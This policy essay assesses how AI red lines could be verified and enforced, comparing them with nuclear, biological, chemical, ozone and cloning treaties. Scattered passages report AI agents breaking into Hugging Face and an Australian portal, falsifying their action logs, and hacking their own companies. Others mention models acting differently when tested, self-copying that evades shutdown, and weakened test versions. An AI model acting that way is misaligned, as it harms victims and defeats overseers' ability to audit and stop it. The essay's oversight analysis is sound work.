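Breaking a rule on how people use AI, or on how a system behaves, leaves much less physical evidence than breaking a limit on large training runs. A police force can search a city's camera footage for one face with a few servers, which satellites cannot detect. Baker and colleagues limited their scheme to projects that occupy thousands of chips for months, so that inspectors would stay out of smaller ones, but many of the uses that the Global Call would prohibit are smaller. Whether anyone can check a ban on these uses depends on what people outside the suspected company or government, such as foreign officials, regulators or reporters, can find out.

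### Which of the campaign's examples an outsider could check

The table ranks six of the campaign's ten examples from easiest to hardest to check. The order is a matter of judgement, and someone who trusts company records more could put self-replication second.

| Red line | Best evidence an outsider could get | Why it ranks here |
|---|---|---|
| Human impersonation | A recorded call or chat | Any customer can collect it without asking permission |
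| Help with weapons of mass destruction | The system's answers to expert testers | Testers need only access to the model, but few people can judge the answers |
| Self-replication | Results of ability tests | Tests can reveal the ability, but only the developer's records would show an unprompted attempt |
| Mass surveillance | Purchase contracts, court cases, leaks | Cameras are visible but the software behind them is not, and the suspect is a government |
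| Autonomous weapons | Wreckage and footage of a strike | The same drone can fly with or without a pilot's approval |
| Nuclear command | Official statements | No state will let a rival inspect its command system |

The ban on impersonation is the easiest of these rules to check because the person being deceived deals directly with the AI system. A regulator in Nairobi can test a shop's telephone assistant in Lyon by calling it, but she cannot test a fraudster's system.

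For weapons, testers have to decide whether an answer would help someone who could not have managed without it. That takes specialists, some of whom need access to secret information. If a user downloads the model and runs it on his own computer, no outsider will see the conversation. Baker and colleagues give an example of a rule that would avoid part of this problem by requiring developers to put each frontier model through specified tests of how far it widens access to weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before deploying it widely. An outsider can check whether a developer ran a test much more easily than whether its model would ever help a terrorist.

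Self-replication raises a similar distinction between being able to do something and doing it, whichever wording the drafters choose. There is also no obvious person to complain about it. A customer fooled by a chatbot may protest, but a copy on a rented server may run unnoticed for months without bothering anyone.

A reporter investigating mass surveillance can count cameras and read public tenders, but the same camera may feed either a guard's screen or a program that identifies every passer-by. The firm that supplies the AI may know more than the public does. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, described one such case to Mounk in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*. In June 2024 Anthropic agreed to let the US Defense Department use its Claude models in classified work, under a contract that restricted mass domestic surveillance and autonomous lethal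 weapons. The department expanded the contract in July 2025 with basically the same restrictions. That autumn a senior official, Emil Michael, decided the restrictions were too onerous. Anthropic gave way on some points but kept the limits on surveillance and weapons, and the department dropped the company and labelled it a supply chain risk.

The campaign's organisers cite the episode on their site, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, as a sign that red lines are gaining ground, and add that more than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their firms to uphold the same limits. The episode is weaker evidence that such limits can be checked, because although Anthropic could refuse to change the terms, outsiders could not see how the department used the model in classified settings. A government can also look for a supplier that does not ask for such terms.

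Autonomous weapons rank lower because the difference between a lawful drone and a forbidden one may be a software setting. Investigators can photograph the wreckage and identify its sensors, but they would need the drone's internal records to prove that nobody had approved the strike. A crash or the army that launched the drone may have destroyed those records.

The rule on nuclear command ranks last, but this matters less than it might seem, because governments have their own reasons to keep it. A means of checking would be most useful for the rule on help with weapons of mass destruction, since the harm could be enormous and testers can get at least some evidence.

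### Tests before release

An AI security institute can test a model before its public release. The developer gives the institute access to a nearly finished version. Examiners set the model tasks that measure a dangerous ability, such as hacking, and separately try to get round the safeguards meant to stop users from exploiting that ability. They report their findings to the developer, who can then strengthen the safeguards or delay the release.

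These tests can miss a great deal. Models can behave differently when they recognise a test. Rare behaviour may also not appear during testing, as could happen in the hundred test calls to Emma, the shop's telephone assistant. Users can also connect a model to new tools after its release, which may give it abilities the examiners never measured.

The tests also come too late to prevent an incident like the one at Hugging Face, which happened during an evaluation. The Future of Life Institute therefore advises OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model internally before its staff use it widely. In an outline for legislation on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed compulsory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

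A test convinces other countries only if they know what it measured. In June 2026, Ball's *What Should Be Done* criticised the US government's new programme for testing frontier models on this point. The executive order called the programme voluntary, but Ball argued that it worked as a licensing system, because the administration had revoked public access to one Anthropic model and asked OpenAI to limit another. The testing was classified, and Ball wrote that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed". He also reported that officials had fired the new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart of Britain's institute, within days of his appointment, and that the remaining staff were reportedly under orders to stop work for much of the period. Ball says he does not speak for OpenAI, though the company has an interest in clear rules for release.

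According to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's guide for companies, the federal framework for cybersecurity evaluations was still voluntary in late November, and several bills for compulsory testing had yet to pass. If Washington told Beijing that a model had passed a secret test, China would have little reason to believe it.

### Evaluators inside companies

An evaluator working inside a company could read the records of internal tests, watch how staff use the newest systems, and ask why a safety check was skipped, which an examiner given only a nearly finished model cannot do. Amodei's outline would require companies to give such evaluators "employee-like access", and he says Anthropic has already taken many of the steps he proposes. This is the only one of the five methods that puts an outsider on site when an agent misbehaves during a test.

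Auditors can find it hard to stay independent of the AI companies they examine. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", because they want the companies to keep working with them. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) quotes the remark in its report on a four-member expert panel whose recommendations Governor Gavin Newsom published on 18 November. The panel wants California to license auditors and to withdraw the licence of any that lose their independence or technical skill. It also suggests that state officials consider assigning evaluations to auditors, so that companies would no longer choose their own.

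Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asked in October whether Anthropic's arrangement would create meaningful oversight. That probably depends on terms such as whether evaluators may publish their findings and whether the company can end their access, which a company can set for itself as long as the arrangement is voluntary. Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue more broadly that outsiders still lack reliable ways to judge developers' safety claims and that third-party audits should fill the gap. Miles Brundage works at an institute devoted to AI verification and several of his co-authors evaluate models for a living, so they would benefit from such audits, but Saurous's remark supports their argument. Illinois has already passed a law requiring annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

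In an international agreement, the evaluator's nationality is also a problem. An American evaluator at OpenAI would do little to reassure China, and the United States would be unlikely to give a Chinese evaluator an employee's level of access, because that access could reveal how to build the model. Encrypted tests that show only a pass or a fail would help with a finished model, but they would not let a foreign evaluator observe an internal experiment.

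### Incident reports

Newsom's panel would cut California's deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours. A shorter deadline helps only after the company has discovered the incident and accepted that it meets the legal definition.

Incidents can easily fall outside the EU's reporting rules. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that legislators wrote the definition of a "serious incident" with AI systems in mind, so a company may have no duty to report an incident involving a frontier model if it caused no physical damage. The European Commission has tried to close the gap with guidelines that count "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents. Its interpretation has some authority because it alone enforces the rules on models. But the phrase most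 naturally describes the theft of a model's weights. It covers an attack by a model on somebody else's servers only if "related to" is read broadly, and a company that wanted to avoid reporting could dispute that reading.

Developers also send reports to the authority that requires them, which may not be the one that needs the information. For example, a developer can report to California without informing Australia. The channel that the United States and China agreed on in September connects only those two governments. The independent treaty body that the Global Call's organisers want could receive every report and pass it to the affected country.

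The Future of Life Institute also asks OpenAI to promise to notify the authorities when a model crosses a dangerous threshold, before it has done any harm. For the Global Call's red line on weapons of mass destruction, that notice would be more useful than a report after somebody had used the model to make such a weapon.

### Whistleblowers

Staff can reveal violations that no test or report would, which matters most for the red lines in the lower half of the table. An engineer who installs face recognition for a police force knows whether it runs on every camera. A drone programmer knows whether the software needs a pilot's approval.

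Laws to protect whistleblowers were written mainly for the staff of AI companies. Newsom's panel wants California to extend its protection to contractors and former employees, who often have the least to lose by talking. Connecticut also protects whistleblowers and has rules on reporting risks inside the company. These laws can stop an employer from punishing somebody who speaks up, but they offer little to a soldier or intelligence officer who would have to reveal a state secret. In some countries, no law would protect an engineer who exposed the police either. Whistleblowers are therefore a fair check on laboratories in countries with independent courts, but they are less useful for checking the governments that most need watching.

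### How long it took to notice the incidents of 2026

Investigators can reconstruct an event afterwards if somebody notices it. Two cases from the summer of 2026 show how much the delay can vary.

On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened files on an Australian government portal. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later, so it had evidently not caught the intrusion itself or not traced it to OpenAI. OpenAI may have known about the intrusion for part of that time or not at all. A 48-hour reporting deadline would shorten only the delay between a company noticing an incident and reporting it. It is also unclear whether anyone outside OpenAI has verified what the agent did.

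The Hugging Face case moved faster because the victim noticed the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were the likely cause and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Outside verification took until 26 August, 46 days after the attack began, when METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, published their findings on the same day as OpenAI's report.

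Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security staff, so five days from the start of the attack to a public announcement is probably close to the best a victim can manage. A school or a small hospital might never have noticed the attack. In both cases, an outsider needed the developer's help to learn whose agent was responsible. OpenAI identified its agents, and METR's investigators could study how the agents had reasoned and worked together only because OpenAI held the records.

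Those records may be unreliable. Robert Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay reprinted in Greek, writes that the agents found a way to falsify the logs of their actions. Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford and signed the Global Call, adds that Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Tencent have also discovered their own agents hacking the company itself, outside businesses or governments. If agents can alter logs, a rule that relies on logs should require the developer to keep a copy where its agents cannot reach it.

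Anthropic's disclosure came on 30 July, ten days after OpenAI's discovery, which may have prompted it. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the evaluations dated back to April, so some of the victims may have waited more than three months to hear. Every incident on Trager's list was found by a company and made public, and nobody can count the ones that companies missed or kept to themselves.

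An investigator with legal powers could do better than METR, which depends on cooperation. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over its agents' attacks, and a court can order a company to hand over documents. No international body can do that to a government. Baker and colleagues mention a partial remedy from nuclear inspections, where a state that refuses to cooperate may be presumed to be hiding a violation. An AI treaty could make refusal itself a breach, so inspectors who were denied access could still report a violation. But even a perfect investigation would come too late to prevent a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic.

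### Constraints that an auditor could check

Because some violations stay hidden for months, drafters have good reason to choose rules that can be checked against records. The lawyers Craig Martin and Michael Kelly build a two-part proposal for the United States and China on this idea. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, 2026) argues that governments can make this restraint credible by constraining both the development and the deployment of advanced AI in ways that others can verify, report on and independently audit.

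A simple calculation shows how the two parts depend on each other. Suppose that over 24 months each country gains 3 points a month if both hold back and 1 point a month if both race, while a country that secretly races as its rival holds back gains 5. If both hold back throughout, each gets 72 points. A country that cheats undetected for three months, roughly the Australian delay, and then faces an open race gets 15 points plus 21, or 36. It would do better by cheating only if it went undetected for more than a year. But if racing secretly gained it 20 points a month, three months would be enough, because it would end up with 81. Martin and Kelly's conclusion is therefore safest if a short lead is worth little. Trump's "Whoever wins AI wins" implies that a short lead is worth a lot, and someone who believes it would need very fast detection before agreeing to hold back.

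A constraint that an auditor can check usually concerns a number or a procedure. Several American proposals from 2026 have this form and bear on the Global Call's examples:

- ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have developers file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated AI research. The reports would use auditable measurements and describe the state of human oversight, and a company would have four business days to report any material change. This bears on the half of the self-replication example that forbids systems to improve themselves without permission.
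- Newsom's panel would make developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, which an auditor could compare with the company's own computing records.
- The panel would also make developers of large systems demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency, which is close to the campaign's termination example.
- Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on common limits that they will not cross until researchers can understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. He would base the limits on perplexity and other measurements.

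Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of 25 per cent would have a perplexity of 4, and one that gave it 50 per cent would have a perplexity of 2, so a lower figure means a better model. An auditor could calculate it in an afternoon on a text that the developer had never seen. A limit would give companies a reason to make their model look worse than it is, so the auditor would have to check that nobody had weakened the test version. Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be.

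Perplexity also isn't directly connected to any of the Global Call's examples. A model that predicts text extremely well can still refuse to help with a weapon, while a weaker model with poor safeguards may help. Baker and colleagues point out more generally that even perfect proof that a model scores below some limit doesn't establish that the limit addresses the danger. Negotiators who choose rules because they are easy to audit may end up with a treaty that everyone follows but that prevents very little.

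Company promises, by contrast, usually address the right dangers but are worded so vaguely that, as Stelling and colleagues found, it is difficult to determine whether a company has kept them.

The shutdown demonstration comes closest to testing for a real danger in a way that an auditor can observe. The auditor could arrive without notice, choose a model, ask the company to stop every running copy, and time how long it takes. She would then check outside services for activity from the agents' accounts. A company that needed three days would fail, even if its safety framework promised a faster shutdown. But the drill covers only the copies that the company knows about, so a company could pass while a model that had copied itself elsewhere kept running.

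## What follows a violation, and how earlier international bans have fared

A developer that fails a shutdown drill, or a government caught hiding a data centre, has a reason to do better only if it faces consequences. How severe those consequences must be depends on what the violator would gain by cheating and how likely others are to notice.

### When cheating stops paying

Call the gain from undetected cheating G, the cost of getting caught C, and the chance of detection p. Count honest compliance as zero. A government that cheats gets G with probability 1 − p and loses C with probability p, so its average result is (1 − p) × G − p × C. Cheating does not pay when that average is zero or less, which happens when:

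p ≥ G / (G + C)

If G is 10 and C is 40, p must be at least 10/50, or 20 per cent, so an inspectorate that caught one cheat in five would be enough. If G is 1,000 and C is still 40, p must be at least 1,000/1,040, or 96 per cent. For a one-in-five detection rate to be enough again, other governments would have to raise the penalty to 4,000.

The gain from a violation varies widely between red lines. A state gains almost nothing by letting a machine launch nuclear weapons, so that ban needs hardly any detection. But leaders who think a secret training run would settle the contest with their rival expect a gain so large that no realistic penalty can offset it.

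The formula also leaves out several things, most of which make deterrence harder. It assumes that a cheat loses the gain when caught. Inspectors can make a state destroy a stockpile, but a trained model is a file that its owners can copy, and the staff will remember how they built it. If the cheat keeps the gain, deterrence requires p ≥ G/C, which is 25 per cent in the first example. In the second, even certain detection would not be enough, because the gain is 1,000 and the penalty is 40.

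Detected violations may also go unpunished. If other governments act on only one proven violation in four, the expected penalty falls from 40 to 10 and the necessary chance of detection rises from 20 to 50 per cent. An honest state that runs a 10 per cent risk of wrongful punishment loses 4 on average, which by itself raises the necessary chance of detection from 20 to 28 per cent.

Fear that a rival is cheating has a larger effect than either. Suppose a government is convinced that its rival is already cheating and expects to lose 30 if it alone keeps the rule, while the other numbers stay the same. It will cheat unless the chance of detection is at least 80 per cent. Inspections that reassure an honest government about its rival may therefore do more good than heavier penalties.

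Finally, the formula describes a decision to break a rule, but some violations happen without one. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have decided that its agents should break into Hugging Face. Penalties also come too late if people lose control of an AI system, as the campaign's supporters point out in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*. But companies do decide whether to skip a required test or release a system without proof of safety, and a government could still punish them for doing either.

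### Who could punish a leading AI power

Governments have five obvious ways to respond to a violation. The table shows who could use each against the two countries with the most advanced developers.

| Consequence | Against the United States or its companies | Against China or its companies |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Anyone with evidence | Anyone with evidence, though censors could keep it from the Chinese public |
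| Loss of market access | Mainly the EU | The United States and the EU |
| Chip export controls | Nobody, though China can restrict raw materials | The United States, with Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan |
| Domestic fines | Federal and state governments; the EU for companies that sell there | The Chinese government; the EU for companies that sell there |
| Referral to the Security Council | Nobody, because of the American veto | Nobody, because of the Chinese veto |

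Publicity is the easiest response to a violation, and it hurts a company that depends on its customers' trust. But it did not get Mistral to publish a safety framework within two years of promising one. Governments can ignore publicity for much longer. The US State Department has said for years that Russia maintains an offensive biological weapons programme. Russia denies it, and the accusation has had no visible effect.

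A fine can be enforced only by a government with power over the offender. The Chinese government has used that power against large technology companies, fining Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) in 2021 for abusing its market position. It is less clear that the Chinese or US government would punish a leading AI developer for a violation that had put it ahead of its foreign rivals.

The size of the fine matters as well. Suppose a developer with a yearly turnover of $50 billion would gain $5 billion by crossing a red line, and would lose that gain if caught. A fine at the top EU rate of 7 per cent would be $3.5 billion, so regulators would need a 59 per cent chance of catching the violation to deter it. Under California's maximum penalty of $1 million, they would need a 99.98 per cent chance. Fines are also useless against mass surveillance or autonomous weapons when the government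 that would have to impose them is the offender.

The Security Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member, but the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto them. When Russia brought a complaint under the Biological Weapons Convention about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine in November 2022, only China voted with it, and the Council took no action. Since 2022 a veto has triggered a debate in the General Assembly, but this only brings publicity. A referral could do more against a third country whose hidden AI project alarmed both Washington and Beijing, because neither would want to veto sanctions. However, the Council's sanctions on North Korea since 2006 have not stopped it from building nuclear weapons.

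### Macron's proposal to close markets

Macron's proposal to the Bridgetown summit would tie market access to agreement with the Paris Call's principles, but the dpa-AFX account does not specify which market. He presumably meant Europe's, which France could not close alone because the EU sets the rules for its single market. The EU could adapt the European Commission's existing power under the AI Act to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

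Losing the European market could cost a company much more than a fine. If the developer in the example earned $10 billion of its turnover in the EU, a year's exclusion would cost it up to that amount and lower the chance of detection needed for deterrence from 59 to 33 per cent.

As Macron described it, though, a company would meet the condition by agreeing to the principles. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have already signed, so they would keep their access after a violation unless the EU also made rules for suspending it. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) is also an awkward basis for excluding anybody, because it opens with the signatories' shared interest in AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all".

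A European ban would also hurt Europeans who use the banned models. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, and the company took them offline, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). Macron called the order "strictly nationalist". He warned that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. If the EU excluded an American model for crossing a red line, it would impose on its own companies the same loss of access that Macron had complained about.

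Washington might also retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on American chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. Macron admitted on 3 December that Europe still depends on Taiwan and the United States for semiconductors and that it is "very difficult" to advance without TSMC and Nvidia (Alliancy, *Emmanuel Macron presse les entreprises d'adopter l'IA… sans cesser d'embaucher des juniors*, 2026).

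European governments are trying to reduce this dependence. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) describes a plan by eight large companies that includes new computing capacity from Mistral and the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML. Ursula von der Leyen said that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year. If the projects succeed, which will take years, the threat to close the market will become more credible because Europeans will have alternatives.

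Other buyers have less influence. China could hardly punish OpenAI or Anthropic by closing its market, since neither offers its models there. A small state's market is worth little to a supplier, so Mia Mottley's emergency switch would protect Barbados from a dangerous system without costing the company much. She said at Bridgetown that small states often cannot contribute to the rules that affect them, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*. Several Caribbean governments that bought AI together under the same conditions would have more influence. Closing a market does not work against a model that people have already downloaded.

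The country that controls the supply is in a stronger position. At the June summit, the G7 discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries or companies access to advanced American models. Washington could make that access conditional on respecting red lines and withdraw it after a violation, but the scheme would put no pressure on the United States itself.

### Chip export controls

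Chip controls are the strongest economic penalty available against China, because so few companies make advanced chips and the machines that produce them. A country cut off from new chips can keep using the ones it has, but it falls further behind with each generation. No government could do the same to the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. China has some leverage through the rare earths and other minerals that chipmakers need, and it has restricted exports of several since 2023.

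However, the United States already restricts advanced chips to China to stay ahead of it. C measures only the additional loss from getting caught, so a government that expects to go without the best chips whatever it does has little more to lose by cheating. The controls would deter a violation only if Washington first relaxed them in return for compliance and threatened to bring them back. After the Commerce Department issued new restrictions on remote access in November 2026, such an exchange seems unlikely to happen soon.

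### The 1963 test ban

Campaigners can point out that rivals have kept to bans before, often when nobody could punish a violation. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They had first tried to ban all tests, but instruments could not reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Once the negotiators left out underground tests, they finished the treaty in less than two weeks.

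The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty set up no inspectorate, because each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from abroad. These explosions scatter radioactive dust, which aircraft can collect outside the country responsible, and the United States launched its first satellites for detecting nuclear explosions the same year. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain ended their atmospheric tests, but France and China did not join and continued theirs until 1974 and 1980. The two superpowers carried out hundreds more tests underground, so the treaty did much more to reduce fallout than to slow the arms race.

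AI negotiators could make a similar bargain by limiting only training runs large enough for satellites to find. Each government could check the limit with its own intelligence agencies, which might suit an American administration that rejects international authorities. But just as weapons designers learned most of what they needed from underground tests, AI developers might get dangerous abilities from runs below the limit or from further training of finished models.

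The comparison with the 1963 test ban fails in two ways. Atmospheric explosions remained easy to detect, whereas a fixed limit on training compute would miss a growing number of dangerous models each year. Voters in 1963 were also worried about radioactive fallout in their children's milk, but a training run produces no fallout, and most people would not know that it had taken place.

### Biological and chemical weapons

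The two major weapons bans of the late twentieth century differ mainly in how states verify compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or keep biological agents and toxins that have no peaceful justification. It has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of violating the convention can complain to the Security Council, where the accused state may hold a veto.

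The Soviet Union, one of the three sponsors of the Biological Weapons Convention, expanded its weapons programme after signing. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work was hidden in Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain. Britain and the United States raised the matter with the Soviet government in private, partly to avoid weakening Mikhail Gorbachev. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. The other parties never imposed a penalty, although the Soviet Union had violated the treaty for more than fifteen years.

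Many AI red lines share a problem with the ban on biological weapons. A laboratory that makes vaccines has much of the equipment it would need to make weapons, and the same AI model can help make either. The Soviet programme is even more discouraging, because it shows that a state can involve tens of thousands of people in a violation for years before one of them tells another country. A big training run is easier to find than a fermenter, but a police force's use of a finished model is not.

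The Chemical Weapons Convention bans a similar class of weapons and has inspectors. States must declare their stockpiles and the factories that handle listed chemicals, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit the sites. Parties may not trade the most dangerous chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Any party can also demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another, though none did in the treaty's first 28 years. Governments seem to have found the request too provocative, or feared that an inspection would find nothing and clear a guilty state.

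OPCW inspectors oversaw the destruction of all declared stockpiles, but they could not stop states from hiding or using undeclared weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later found that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine in several attacks after it joined. Russia and China vetoed Security Council sanctions in February 2017. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase that April, and a year later it attacked again with Britain and France. The OPCW's members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021.

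Russia's case is a better guide to what a powerful state would face. In 2018 the former spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned with a Soviet-designed nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the substance, and Britain accused the Russian state, which denied it. More than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats, and the United States and others also imposed some sanctions. Russia stayed in the treaty and kept its seat on the OPCW's governing council until 2023, when other members did not re-elect it.

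The chemical treaty is the best model for routine checks on companies, because inspectors have visited thousands of private plants without exposing trade secrets. An AI inspectorate could likewise compare declared activity with what it finds on site. Evidence of an AI violation would be harder to verify, however. Several laboratories can analyse a blood sample from Salisbury and get the same answer, whereas an AI developer holds the logs that would prove a violation, and its AI agents may be able to falsify them. Inspectors can also confirm that a tonne of mustard agent is gone by watching workers burn it, but they can't be sure that nobody kept a copy of a deleted model.

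### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best precedent for Macron's idea, since it shows that trade measures can persuade countries to join a ban. Its parties agreed to reduce, and later to end, the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans. They also agreed not to buy these chemicals from countries outside the agreement, and later extended the ban to some products that contained them, which gave countries that exported refrigerators a commercial reason to join. South Korea joined in 1992, probably partly because of the trade measures. Poorer countries had extra time to make the change and, from 1990, a fund to help them pay for it. Every UN member has now joined, and the parties have ended about 99 per cent of the production and use of the listed chemicals.

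Governments report their own production and trade, and scientists measure the chemicals in the air. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for about five years. Data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities closed illegal producers, and emissions had fallen back by 2019 without other countries having to punish China. Cooperation was easy because the offenders were small factories and the government had nothing to gain by protecting them.

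The parties treated Russia similarly when it failed to end CFC production by the 1996 deadline. They limited its exports of the chemicals, and foreign donors helped pay to close the factories. An AI agreement could take the same approach to countries that want to comply but lack testing staff or secure data centres.

A few large companies supply most of the world's advanced AI, as was the case with CFCs. But manufacturers had alternatives to CFCs by the time governments banned them, so consumers lost very little. No safer product gives a government everything it wants from a frontier model. The United States, the biggest producer of CFCs and the biggest market for them, was also among the countries that imposed the trade measures. A European measure aimed at American companies would have to work against the United States.

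The Montreal Protocol's trade measures were aimed mainly at countries that stayed outside the treaty, rather than at parties that cheated. Macron's condition has the same limitation, although it might bring more developers into the Paris Call.

### Human cloning

The UN tried and failed to ban human cloning, although advocates of limits on AI sometimes mention cloning as proof that people can decide not to use a technology. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning, which is cloning to produce a baby. Practically every government opposed this kind of cloning, but the United States, Costa Rica and others also wanted to forbid the cloning of embryos for medical research. Countries with research programmes, including Britain and China, refused to accept the wider ban.

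The two camps were so evenly matched that a motion to postpone the matter passed by 80 votes to 79 in November 2003. The General Assembly gave up on a treaty and in March 2005 adopted a declaration asking states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". The vote was 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions. The declaration is not binding and includes no means of checking compliance, and its qualifying phrase lets each government decide which forms of cloning to prohibit.

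The campaign for AI red lines could repeat this mistake. Governments willing to ban uncontrolled self-copying by AI systems might end up with no ban at all if negotiators also insisted on a moratorium on frontier models or a ban on superintelligence. Supporters of the wider ban would reply that a narrow one leaves out the real danger. Opponents of embryo research believed the same about a treaty that banned only the cloning of babies.

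No one has credibly shown that a cloned human has been born since then, but the declaration probably had little to do with it. Many countries ban reproductive cloning in their own laws, and doctors who tried it would risk their careers. The technique was also unreliable. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 cloned embryos. Above all, almost any penalty was enough because there was almost nothing to gain from cheating. A cloned baby would give a state no military advantage and a company hardly any customers. By contrast, the developers of frontier AI models expect enormous profits, and their governments expect power as well.
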